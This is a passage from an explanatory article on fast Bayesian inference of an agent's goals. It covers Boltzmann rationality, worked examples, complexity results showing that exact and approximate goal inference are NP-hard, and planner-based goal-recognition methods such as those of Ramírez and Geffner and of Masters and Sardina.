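# Fast Bayesian inference of an agent's goals from few observations

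## How Bayes' rule turns actions into beliefs about goals

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, as long as it acts towards some goal. The observer is whoever or whatever watches the agent and tries to identify that goal. People do this constantly, from very little evidence. When someone crosses a kitchen and takes down a teapot, everyone else in the room knows they are about to make tea. Psychologists want to explain how people do this, and engineers want to build machines that can do the same, usually so that the machines can help.

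Researchers also call the Bayesian approach inverse planning because it runs a model of planning in reverse. A planning model takes a goal and returns the actions that would make sense for an agent with that goal. The observer calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, then shifts belief towards the goals that make those actions more probable. The result is a probability for every candidate instead of a single guess, which matters when there are few observations. This takes a lot of computation because the observer has to solve a planning problem for each goal it considers. In many uses, it also has to finish while the agent is still acting.

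### States, actions and goals

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (the ways the world can be), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another) and rewards (numbers for what the agent gains or loses). "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models a maze 17 squares wide and nine high as a small MDP. The agent can move in eight compass directions or stay put. Moving straight or staying put costs 1, and moving diagonally costs √2. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. The paper also describes golf as an MDP. The state includes the score and where the ball lies, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transitions are uncertain because shots go astray,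 and every stroke costs 1.

A reward function gives a number to each state or action, so it can express any mixture of likes and dislikes. A goal is the special case that rewards only reaching certain states. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a set of end states. For example, someone who wants to get to the station has a goal, but if they also hate rain and would settle for a café, their preferences are closer to a reward function.

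The difference between goals and reward functions matters because an observer can list the possible goals. Leaving walls aside, the maze has 153 squares and so 153 possible destinations, whereas a reward function for the same maze consists of 153 real numbers. The list of goals can still grow quickly. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) also allowed goals of the form "get to this square by way of that one", of which a grid of 153 squares has more than 23,000.

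A planner is an algorithm that takes an MDP and a goal and works out what to do. Goal inference uses the cost-to-go that the planner computes for each action the agent could take now. This is the cost of the best route to the goal that begins with that action. If the problem uses rewards instead of costs, the counterpart is the Q-value, the best return the agent can expect after taking the action.

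### Bayes' rule for goals

With those pieces in place the rule itself is short:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | state 1, goal) × P(action 2 | state 2, goal) × …

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. The product of the remaining terms is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent has that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the goal given those actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal and then divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. When the observer sees another action, the old posterior becomes the new prior and is multiplied by the probability of that action under each goal.

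A detour through a particular square always fits the goal of reaching a destination by way of that square better than it fits the goal of simply reaching the destination. An observer who gave both kinds of goal equal priors would therefore infer a hidden waypoint from every detour. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe gave simple goals a higher prior by a constant factor, so in their model the waypoint goal became more probable only after repeated detours through the same spot.

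The formula leaves out the transition probabilities. They are part of the probability of what the observer saw, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the same factors appear in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel. For example, ice on the pavement makes a walker slip whatever the walker's destination. The planner still has to account for the ice, because a sensible walker does.

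Multiplying the terms also makes the strong assumption that each action is independent of the earlier ones, given the state and the goal. An agent that has misremembered where its goal lies will take several wrong steps in a row because of that one mistake, but the formula counts each step as separate evidence.

### Boltzmann rationality

What remains is P(action | state, goal), the link between wanting something and doing something. The simplest link would be perfect efficiency, with the agent always taking a best action. It fails at the first slip: one inefficient step gives the true goal a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. So the observer needs a model in which good actions are likely and bad ones merely unlikely. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality:

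P(action | state, goal) = exp(−β × cost-to-go of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(−β × cost-to-go) over every available action

With Q-values the minus signs disappear, because a high value is good and a high cost is bad. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect efficiency. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and cost, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the units of cost.

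Take a corridor with goal A at the left end, goal B at the right end and the agent somewhere in the middle. Each step costs one move, both priors are 0.5, and β is 1. Suppose the agent wants A, which is d squares away. If it steps left, the whole trip takes d moves. If it steps right, the trip takes d + 2, because the agent wastes one move and spends another undoing it. The probability of a step left is therefore

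exp(−d) ÷ (exp(−d) + exp(−d − 2)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88

By the same reasoning, an agent that wants B steps left with probability 0.12. After one step left, the posterior for A is (0.5 × 0.88) ÷ (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12), or 0.88. After a second, it is 0.88² ÷ (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98.

Odds make the pattern easier to see. Every step left multiplies the odds on A by e², about 7.4, and every step right divides them by the same amount, so one step each way puts the observer back at even odds. A sceptical observer who began with a prior of 0.1 for A would reach 0.45 after one step and 0.86 after two. The choice of β matters at least as much:

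| β | Posterior for A after one step left | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The same step can thus count as no evidence or as near proof, depending on a number that the observer usually has to guess or fit. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum fitted it to their participants' judgments and got 2 in one experiment and 5 in another. They attributed the higher value to less noisy paths in that experiment.

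The corridor also shows why the formula needs the cost-to-go of every action, including the ones the agent did not take. If A is ten squares away and B is four squares away in the other direction, and the agent steps towards A, then reaching A takes ten moves in all, counting that step, and reaching B takes six. An observer who compared only exp(−10) with exp(−6) would favour B by about 55 to 1 because B is nearer, even though the agent had just moved away from it. Dividing by the sum over all the actions removes this bias towards nearer goals, because it compares the chosen action with its alternatives under the same goal.

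Researchers differ on which cost-to-go to use in the formula. Bajgar and colleagues use the optimal one, as in the corridor example, which assumes that the agent may make a mistake now but will act perfectly from then on. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe computed values for an agent that goes on making mistakes at the same rate. Such an agent needs more moves to travel the same distance, so in a long corridor a wrong step adds about 2.4 moves instead of 2, and the first step left would take the posterior for A to 0.92 instead of 0.88. Two "Boltzmann" observers can therefore disagree, although the difference here is small.

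*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains why to use an exponential rather than some other curve that favours better actions, with an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959. The argument assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and not on which other actions are available. For any three actions, the ratio of the first to the second, times the ratio of the second to the third, must equal the ratio of the first to the third. The function that turns differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products. If better actions are also always more likely, that function must be an exponential.

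Pitis offers this as an account of how an agent should choose, which is not evidence that people choose that way, and the premise fails when actions resemble one another. Suppose someone describes the corridor with two separate actions for going right, one starting with the left foot and one with the right. A step left now has probability 0.79 for an agent that wants A and 0.06 for one that wants B. The posterior for A after one step left rises from 0.88 to 0.93, though nothing about the agent or the corridor has changed. As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point to random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which the agent takes the best option after a random amount is added to the value of each. Boltzmann rationality is still the default, and most of the methods for speeding up goal inference assume it or a close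 variant.

### Where the idea came from

This model draws on two lines of work. Engineers had studied how to recover an objective from behaviour since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control, which Bajgar and colleagues trace to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. Ng and Russell already recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

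The other line came from developmental psychology. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues had shown infants a circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object, and then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still took the curved path than when it went straight, as if they had expected it to take the shortest available path. Gergely and Csibra described this as a kind of deduction from a principle of rational action. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe thought deduction too brittle for such ambiguous evidence, and in 2005 they replaced it with Bayes' rule applied to a planning model. They proposed the name "inverse planning" by analogy with the old description of vision as inverse graphics.

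The argument for building in a planner also explains why the approach suits short observations. Earlier statistical methods learned from data which actions tend to go with which goals, so they needed many examples, and what they learned no longer applied when a wall moved. An observer with a planner can work out what a sensible agent would do in a maze the observer has never seen, so it needs the few actions it sees only to distinguish between goals.

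### What an answer costs

An assistant has to infer a person's goal while the person is still acting, whereas a psychologist fitting a model to last month's data can wait an hour for the posterior. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues describe a person who puts three plates on a table and asks a robot for the forks and knives. The robot should infer that the table is for three and fetch three of each. Their assistant recomputes the posterior after each human action, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over the goals that remain possible. Shared control of a cursor or robot arm leaves even less time. The system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) updates its goal probabilities from the user's steering during the movement. People laying a table or steering a cursor make their next move within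 about a second, so a slower answer describes a situation that has already passed, and the robot may arrive with forks after the person has fetched their own.

To process one action, the observer needs a likelihood for each goal, and each likelihood needs the cost-to-go of every action available at that moment. The multiplications and the final division take almost no time; the planning takes nearly all of it. So, roughly:

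total cost = number of goals × planning effort per step × number of steps

In the corridor, planning takes only a subtraction. Suppose instead that there are 100 candidate goals and planning takes a twentieth of a second for each. The observer then needs five seconds to process each action and 100 seconds for a task of 20 steps. To process each action within a second, it must either consider at most 20 goals or plan five times as fast.

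The observer can also choose when to do the computation. Value iteration, the textbook planner for MDPs, repeatedly updates every state's cost-to-go from those of its neighbours until the values stop changing. An observer that runs it for every goal beforehand only has to look up the answers later. Two figures therefore describe a method better than one total: the start-up cost, which is the computation before the first observation, and the marginal cost, which is the computation for each further observation.

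*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) measured both the start-up time and the additional time per step. In a taxi puzzle with three goals and 125 states, value iteration took about two seconds to start up, and its additional time per step rounded to zero. In a maze of doors, keys and gems, also with three goals but about 100,000 states, its values had still not converged after 55 minutes of start-up. The paper's own method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, plans a little at a time as new observations arrive. In the same maze, it started in 3.3 seconds and then took 0.7 seconds per step. Later versions are quicker. *Research Statement* (Xuan) gives a range of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor.

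Neither figure alone is enough to tell which method is better. A warehouse robot that works in one building with a known list of jobs can do its planning overnight, so only the marginal computing time matters. If a household robot is in an unfamiliar kitchen when somebody needs help, it has to do the start-up computation while that person waits.

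## Why exact goal inference becomes intractable

Planning for 100 goals at a twentieth of a second each is a relatively easy case. The number of goals and the computation needed to plan for each one can both grow exponentially with the number of things in the agent's world, and the total computation depends on their product. Plans and beliefs that the observer cannot see multiply that total further.

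### Planning, goals and hidden plans

Planning can take a lot of computation even for one goal. Value iteration has to visit every state, and a kitchen with 20 yes-or-no facts (the kettle is full, the drawer is open) has 2²⁰ states, about a million. Forty facts give about a trillion. "Classical" planners avoid listing the states by working from a short description of the facts and of what each action changes. They assume that the outcome of every action is certain. But a short description can still require a very long plan. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length n of the problem's description (for example, as n² or n³). No known algorithm solves every classical planning problem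 in polynomial time.

An observer that relies on a planner also faces this difficulty. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ramírez and Geffner's well-known translation of goal recognition into classical planning, in which the observer solves two planning problems for every candidate goal. With 100 goals, the observer has to solve 200 problems, any of which may take a long time.

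When an agent can want several things at once, the number of possible combinations of goals grows exponentially. Blokpoel's (2010) master's thesis, *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble, watches him reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar, and concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might also want to see how many bars are left, to bring her one, or to pretend that he did not hear her ask him to clean his room. If there are n such wants and he may have any mixture of them, the observer must consider 2ⁿ combinations. If each combination takes a twentieth of a second to evaluate, ten wants take 51 seconds per action, 20 take over 14 hours, and 30 take about 20 months.

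Hidden plans and beliefs add a sum inside the likelihood. Multiplying one probability per action no longer works if the agent is following a plan it made earlier, or acting on a belief that may be false. The observer then needs

P(actions | goal) = the sum, over every plan and belief, of P(plan, belief | goal) × P(actions | plan, belief)

An agent that walks ten squares east and ten squares north, one square at a time, has 184,756 shortest routes to choose from. The number of possible beliefs also grows quickly. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) treats each hypothesis as a combination of a goal, beliefs and a plan. Suppose there are four closed boxes, and the agent may believe that each holds a red key, a blue key or nothing. There are 81 possible sets of beliefs, and combining them with three possible goals gives 243 hypotheses before counting plans. With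 eight boxes, the same count gives 19,683 hypotheses.

A sum with many terms isn't always slow to compute, though. Suppose the observer missed the middle of the walk, and the agent chose each step afresh from where it stood. The observer can then work through the 121 squares of the grid, storing the total probability of all the ways to reach each one, without listing the routes. This works because only the current square affects what happens next. If the agent instead settled on a route at the start, its next step also depends on that route, so tracking squares alone isn't enough. Establishing that goal inference is hard therefore requires a proof that no such shortcut works in every case, which counting hypotheses doesn't provide.

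### The NP-hardness result

*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2013) supplied one. The input to their problem is a Bayesian network and the observed states and actions. The network is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The variables stand for states, actions and goals. The output is the most probable combination of values for the goal variables. In the kitchen example, one goal variable could be how hungry the son is (a little, medium or very) and another whether he wants something sweet (yes or no).

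The problem is NP-hard even though the tables already contain the results of planning and the output is one combination instead of a probability for each. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare polynomial and exponential running times for an input of size 50. An algorithm whose time grows as n² takes 25 milliseconds, and one whose time grows as 2ⁿ takes 130,312 days, or about 357 years.

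The proof in Blokpoel's thesis translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into goal inference. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three true-or-false variables with "or", such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each clause becomes an action that the agent takes exactly when the clause is true. For example, the son opens the fridge if he wants a drink, or wants to fetch his mother some milk, or does not want to stay quiet. The observer sees the agent take every action. Some combination of goals accounts for all the actions exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast algorithm for goal inference would also give a fast algorithm for 3SAT and every other problem in NP.

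This result doesn't apply to the maze models of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, which allowed a single goal, a goal that changed along the way, or a main goal served by one subgoal at a time. Blokpoel showed that all three are tractable because their networks have a small treewidth, which roughly means that an algorithm can split the network into small, overlapping groups of variables and work through them one group at a time. He attributed this partly to the simplicity of the experiments, since people often pursue several goals at once. Representing every combination of goals as one value of a single variable doesn't help, because that variable then needs exponentially many values.

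### Which restrictions help

An NP-hard problem can still be easy to solve when some parameter of the input, k, stays small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f can be any function of k, however fast it grows. When k is 5 and n is 1,000, an algorithm that runs in 2ᵏ × n steps takes 32,000 steps, while one that runs in 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰¹.

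Blokpoel and colleagues studied five parameters. Three are the number of observed actions, the number of possible values for each action, and the number of goal variables, which is how many goals the agent may pursue at once. The others are the number of possible values for each goal variable and the distance from certainty, 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most probable combination. Zeppi and Blokpoel report these results:

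| What stays small | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Goals pursued at once and values per goal | Yes |
| Distance from certainty and values per goal | Yes |
| Observed actions, values per action and goals pursued at once | No |
| Observed actions, values per action and values per goal | No |
| Distance from certainty alone | No known result |

The number of possible goal combinations explains the first row. If there are k goals with g values each, there are gᵏ combinations. Four goals with three values each make 81. Forty goals with two values make about a trillion, as do four goals with 1,000 values, so keeping only one of the two numbers small isn't enough. An earlier proof by Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, for a paper with the same title as the thesis, required only that the agent pursue few goals, but it assumed that every variable had a limited number of values.

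The second row depends on how probable the best combination is. If one combination has probability 0.9, all the others share the remaining 0.1, so a search can discard any group of combinations whose total probability is too small to include the best one. In Blokpoel's kitchen example, the best explanation (a little hunger and a wish for something sweet) has probability 0.6 and the next best has 0.3.

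Exact inference can be intractable even when the observer has seen only a few actions, because a single action that depends on all the goals at once can encode an entire 3SAT formula. A few actions also tend to fit several explanations, so p is low unless the prior strongly favours one of them. When p is low, the observer must rely on the condition in the first row, that the agent has few simultaneous goals and few possible values for each.

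Blokpoel predicted from the two positive results that people would infer goals quickly and accurately when the agent pursues few goals at once or when one explanation clearly stands out, and slowly or inaccurately when neither is true.

### Approximation is hard too

The usual first reply, that an approximate answer is enough, can mean at least three things, as Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013) point out in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*. An approximate explanation may be nearly as probable as the best one, resemble it, or have a high chance of being it. Meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting another. For example, two explanations with almost equal probabilities may have no goals in common.

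*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) collects hardness results for finding the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1. This is because, in the 3SAT translation, a combination of goals that violates any clause has probability zero, so an algorithm that found any combination with nonzero probability would already have solved the formula.

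Under Boltzmann rationality, every action has nonzero probability under every goal, but inference is still hard. Suppose that an action is e² times less likely when none of the agent's goals explains it, as in the corridor at β = 1, and that the agent takes each action ten times. With equal priors, a combination of goals that leaves one of the actions unexplained is at least e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times less probable than one that explains them all. An algorithm that always found a combination within a factor of 100 million of the most probable one would therefore still solve 3SAT.

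Sampling has a similar weakness. Kwisthout and van Rooij consider an observer that draws random settings of the hidden variables, finds the best explanation under each setting, and takes a majority vote. The smaller the majority, the more samples the observer needs. With two candidate explanations, a standard bound guarantees 95 per cent reliability from about 150 samples if one explanation is best in 60 per cent of the settings, and from about 15,000 if it is best in 51 per cent. With 20 hidden yes-or-no variables, the margin can be as small as one in a million, and the bound then requires more than a trillion samples.

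They show that this method becomes tractable if each variable has few values, the network has a small treewidth, and the hidden variables seldom change which explanation is best. They also say that anyone who claims a tractable approximation should define "approximate", identify the parameters that stay small, prove that small values suffice, and give evidence that the values are small in the situations of interest. Their evidence for the last item is indirect. Limiting treewidth helps machine-learning systems avoid overfitting, so human learning may limit it too. They knew of no study that directly measured how often hidden variables change the best explanation.

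Approximate inference may be tractable only under the same restrictions as exact inference. Kwisthout (2015) wrote that it was still unclear whether the most probable explanation with hidden variables could be tractable to approximate under different conditions from those that make it tractable to find exactly. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, addressed the corresponding question for computing probabilities.

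### What a fast method has to explain

NP-hardness describes only the worst case, not how often people or robots meet hard inputs, so goal inference by a particular observer in a particular kitchen may still be fast. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) used exact inference over hundreds of goals as a benchmark in Block Words, a task in which people guess the word someone is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Exact inference over that many goals is manageable if each goal needs little planning.

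The hardness results limit what a fast demonstration can show. Kwisthout and colleagues observe that an algorithm for an intractable problem can run fast and perform well only on a subset of inputs. A good result on three goals in one maze therefore supports a claim only about similar inputs. Whoever proposes the method has to identify what those inputs have in common, or nobody can tell whether it will still work with ten more objects.

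Cognitive scientists have tried to avoid this obligation. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued that people only behave as if they performed rational calculations, just as a bird's wing approximates an optimal design although the bird knows no aerodynamics. On this view, the calculations can be intractable because nobody carries them out. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine five possible meanings of "as if" and conclude that none removes the problem.

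Researchers have found no non-computational physical process that solves NP-hard problems efficiently, and the paper extends the point to quantum computers. NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, whatever it runs on, including unconscious computation and computation spread across a neural network. Working out the answers in advance, through evolution or learning, would succeed for a fixed list of situations, as it does for the warehouse robot that plans overnight, but people understand actions in an unlimited range of new situations.

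The remaining two readings are that people use a heuristic or an approximation. A fast heuristic must differ from the intractable function on infinitely many inputs (again assuming P ≠ NP). If people use the heuristic, the theory should therefore specify the function that the heuristic computes instead of the intractable one. An approximation with a guaranteed error bound would avoid this objection, but computing one is often NP-hard too. Engineers face a similar problem when a shortcut gives different probabilities from Bayes' rule, because they then need separate evidence that those probabilities are accurate.

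Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one version of the "as if" explanation, in which people may compute a restricted function that matches the rational one on the inputs they normally meet but not on others. This preserves the Bayesian account only if someone can explain what makes the normal inputs easy.

### Could social conventions make the problem easy?

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has suggested an answer, which he calls mindshaping. Imitation, teaching and norms make people more alike and more predictable, so understanding one another takes less computation. These social processes, more than the observer's own reasoning, make people easy to interpret. For example, someone who joins a queue at a bakery is easy to interpret because everybody in the town has learned to queue in the same way.

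Zeppi and Blokpoel tested the idea by matching each supposed effect of mindshaping to one of the five parameters. Ritual may reduce the number of actions that people perform and observe, and shared customs may reduce the number of actions available, but neither restriction makes inference tractable. Habit and codified culture may limit how many goals people pursue at once, and teaching and norms may make each action less ambiguous, which brings p closer to 1. These last two effects help, but both positive results also require that each goal have few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known form of mindshaping that guarantees this. Shared intentions are not enough, because a community can share an enormous number of them.

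Their conclusion depends on the results known so far, so either a new proof or a new social mechanism could fill the gap. They also consider a mental process that picks out the few relevant intentions before inference begins. That process would also have to be fast, and deciding what is relevant is a notoriously hard problem. Designers of artificial observers can sometimes avoid this problem by fixing a short list of goals in advance, or they can use cues in the agent's behaviour to propose a few candidates, at the risk of leaving out the true goal.

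## Cheaper likelihoods from fast planners and from planning as inference

Value iteration computes a cost-to-go for every state, including states the agent will never visit. An observer who has seen only a few actions uses little of that computation. To avoid this waste, the observer can run a fast planner a couple of times for each goal and compare the costs of whole plans. The observer can also treat planning as probabilistic inference, which still visits every state but produces a table that can be reused for every later observation.

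### Two plans per goal

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner began with a yes-or-no test in *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009). A goal passes if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions. To check this, the observer solves two planning problems, one for the goal alone and one for the goal plus the observed actions. In the simplest form of the test, given in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), the goal passes if the two problems have the same optimal cost. The test again assumes that the agent is perfectly efficient, so one wasted step can eliminate the true goal.

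Their next paper replaced the test with a probability. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, compare the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan that does not:

Δ = cost of the cheapest plan with the observed actions − cost of the cheapest plan without them

P(observed actions | goal) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ))

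This is Boltzmann rationality applied to a choice between two whole plans instead of between single actions. If following the observed actions adds a lot to the cost of the agent's plan, Δ is large and the likelihood is close to zero. If avoiding them would add to the cost, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

Take a grid of nine squares, where the agent can move up, down, left or right at a cost of 1:

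| L | M | R |
|---|---|---|
|   | x |   |
|   | s |   |

The agent starts at s and wants to reach L, M or R, with equal priors. Its first move is up, to x. Let β be the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.3), so that every extra step makes a plan ten times less likely. If the agent wants M, the shortest plan with this move takes two steps and the shortest plan without it takes four, so Δ is −2 and the likelihood is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100), or 0.99. If the agent wants L or R, it needs three steps either way, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The posterior is 0.50 for M and 0.25 each for L and R. The yes-or-no test would have kept all three goals, because each has an optimal plan that begins with a move up.

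Ordinary planners have no option to require that a plan include the observed actions, or that it omit at least one of them. Ramírez and Geffner therefore add a made-up fact to the task description, which becomes true only when the agent has performed the observed actions in order. The planner then looks for one plan that achieves the goal with this fact true and another with it false. Any classical planner can do this without modification. The method also tolerates gaps in the observations, because other actions may come between the observed ones.

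In their example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals. Its path is optimal for none of them, so the yes-or-no test rejects all six. After six steps, Δ is 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C, so at β = 1 the observations are about 7.6 times as likely under C as under A.

### What a fast planner gets wrong

In the Block Words spelling task, 20 candidate words require solving 40 planning problems. On 2010 hardware, an optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes to solve all 40. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took about 53 seconds.

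The greedy planner did badly when there were few observations. Ramírez and Geffner gave each planner a sample of the agent's actions and checked whether the true word was among those rated most likely. With a tenth of the actions, which in this task is about one, the optimal planner always had the true word among its top choices, though on average six words tied for first place. The greedy planner never had the true word among its top choices with a tenth of the actions, and did 54 per cent of the time with half. This is probably because a single observation changes the length of a plan by only a step or two, and a greedy plan can easily be longer than the best one by more than that. In a package-delivery task with ten goals, both planners always had the true goal among their top choices when given half the actions, and the greedy one took 5 seconds instead of 813.

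Even with perfect planning, the formula is approximate. The exact likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all plans that include the observed actions, but Ramírez and Geffner keep only the best of these plans. In their example, a goal has four equally good plans, and only one fits the observations. The formula gives a likelihood of one half, but the correct value is one quarter. Shirin Sohrabi and colleagues later reduced this error by finding several good plans for each goal and adding their probabilities, as *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes.

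### Fewer calls while the agent moves

An observer that works while the agent is acting must repeat both planner calls for every goal after every observation. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) reduces these repeated calls in two steps for agents that travel across a map.

They first replaced the optimal plan that omits the observed actions with the optimal plan overall, which the observer can compute once per goal before the agent sets off. They proved that the two versions of Δ are equal unless every optimal plan for the goal includes the observed actions. This is the case for M in the small grid, where going straight up is the only optimal route. The simpler Δ for M is 0 instead of −2, and the three goals tie.

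They then dropped the agent's history. The distance the agent has already covered is the same whatever its goal, so it cannot affect which goal has the lowest Δ. This leaves

Δ = cost from the current position to the goal − cost from the start to the goal

A security guard at an airport could therefore rank the boarding gates from a passenger's entrance and present position, without tracking detours for a newspaper or coffee. If the entrances and gates are known in advance, the observer can compute the ranking for every position beforehand and look it up later. On a map, one run of a standard shortest-path algorithm from the agent's position also gives the distance to every gate.

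Masters and Sardina guarantee the same ranking, which is weaker than the same probabilities. The corridor from the first section, with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right, makes the difference visible. With equal priors and β = 1, one step left gives:

| How the observer scores the step | Posterior for A |
|---|---|
| Cost-to-go of each available action | 0.88 |
| Cheapest plan with the step against cheapest plan without it | 0.89 |
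| Cheapest plan with the step against cheapest plan | 0.81 |
| Current position and start only | 0.73 |

A ranks first in every row, which is enough for a guard deciding which gate to watch. A robot that acts only when it is at least 80 per cent sure would wait with the last formula but act with any of the others.

The shortcut also works only if the observer can infer everything relevant about the agent's situation from its position. This is true on a map but not in a kitchen, where seeing someone at the sink doesn't reveal whether the kettle is full. And because the shortcut leaves out the path, an agent that walks straight to a gate gets the same score as one that first zigzags past all the other gates. Masters and Sardina addressed this second problem in a separate paper, *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019), with a formula that lowers the observer's confidence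 when the agent's behaviour looks inefficient.

Their formula also gives a distance from each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. Suppose a passenger enters 50 metres from gate A and 60 metres from gate B, and the gates are 30 metres apart. The distance for A is (30 + 50 − 60) ÷ 2, or 10 metres. With more gates, the observer repeats the calculation for each rival and takes the smallest result. This uses 2n − 1 planner calls for n goals and needs no observations.

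Other researchers still used a planner but called it fewer times. Mor Vered and Gal Kaminka plan once from the start to each goal, then after each observation plan only from the agent's current state and attach the result to the path already seen. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) calls this approach goal mirroring. It needs one planner call per goal per observation instead of two. Vered and Kaminka also discard a goal once the agent has turned away from it by more than a set angle, and they score goals by the ratio of the two costs instead of the difference. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) reports that the ratio and the difference give similar rankings.

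Calling the planner once per goal is still slow when there are many goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a recogniser of this kind on a hacking scenario with 20 possible goals. After seeing a quarter of the hacker's actions, it ranked the true goal first in every case. But it took over five minutes per action, so they used it only as an offline benchmark.

Landmarks make it possible to compare goals without running a planner. A landmark is something that every successful plan for a goal must bring about, such as hot water for making tea. Ramon Pereira and colleagues extract the landmarks for each goal in advance and compare them with what the agent has done so far. A later version by Vered and colleagues scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. This comparison takes almost no time, but an early action often achieves no landmark, or one that many goals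 share. For example, boiling a kettle doesn't distinguish between making tea, coffee and instant noodles, because all three need hot water.

This kind of saving matters even more for robots, because planning a collision-free movement is harder than planning a route. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) notes that scoring one observation against one goal can take many minutes if the planner accounts for all the limits on the robot's movement. Its method instead computes a reasonable trajectory to each goal in advance, then measures how far the observed positions are from it.

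Learned recognisers can use the same costs. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* combines a neural network with plan costs computed offline or by fast suboptimal planners, and *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) builds on the same idea. The planner supplies knowledge of the task, and the network learns how actual agents deviate from the lowest-cost plan. Networks can also output the posterior directly, without a planner, but they then need much more training.

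### When the agent has ruined its own plan

All the formulas based on plan costs assume that the agent can still reach its goal. If no plan both includes the observed actions and achieves the goal, the cost of complying is infinite and the likelihood is zero. The observer then rules out that goal, even though the agent may have wanted it and made a mistake.

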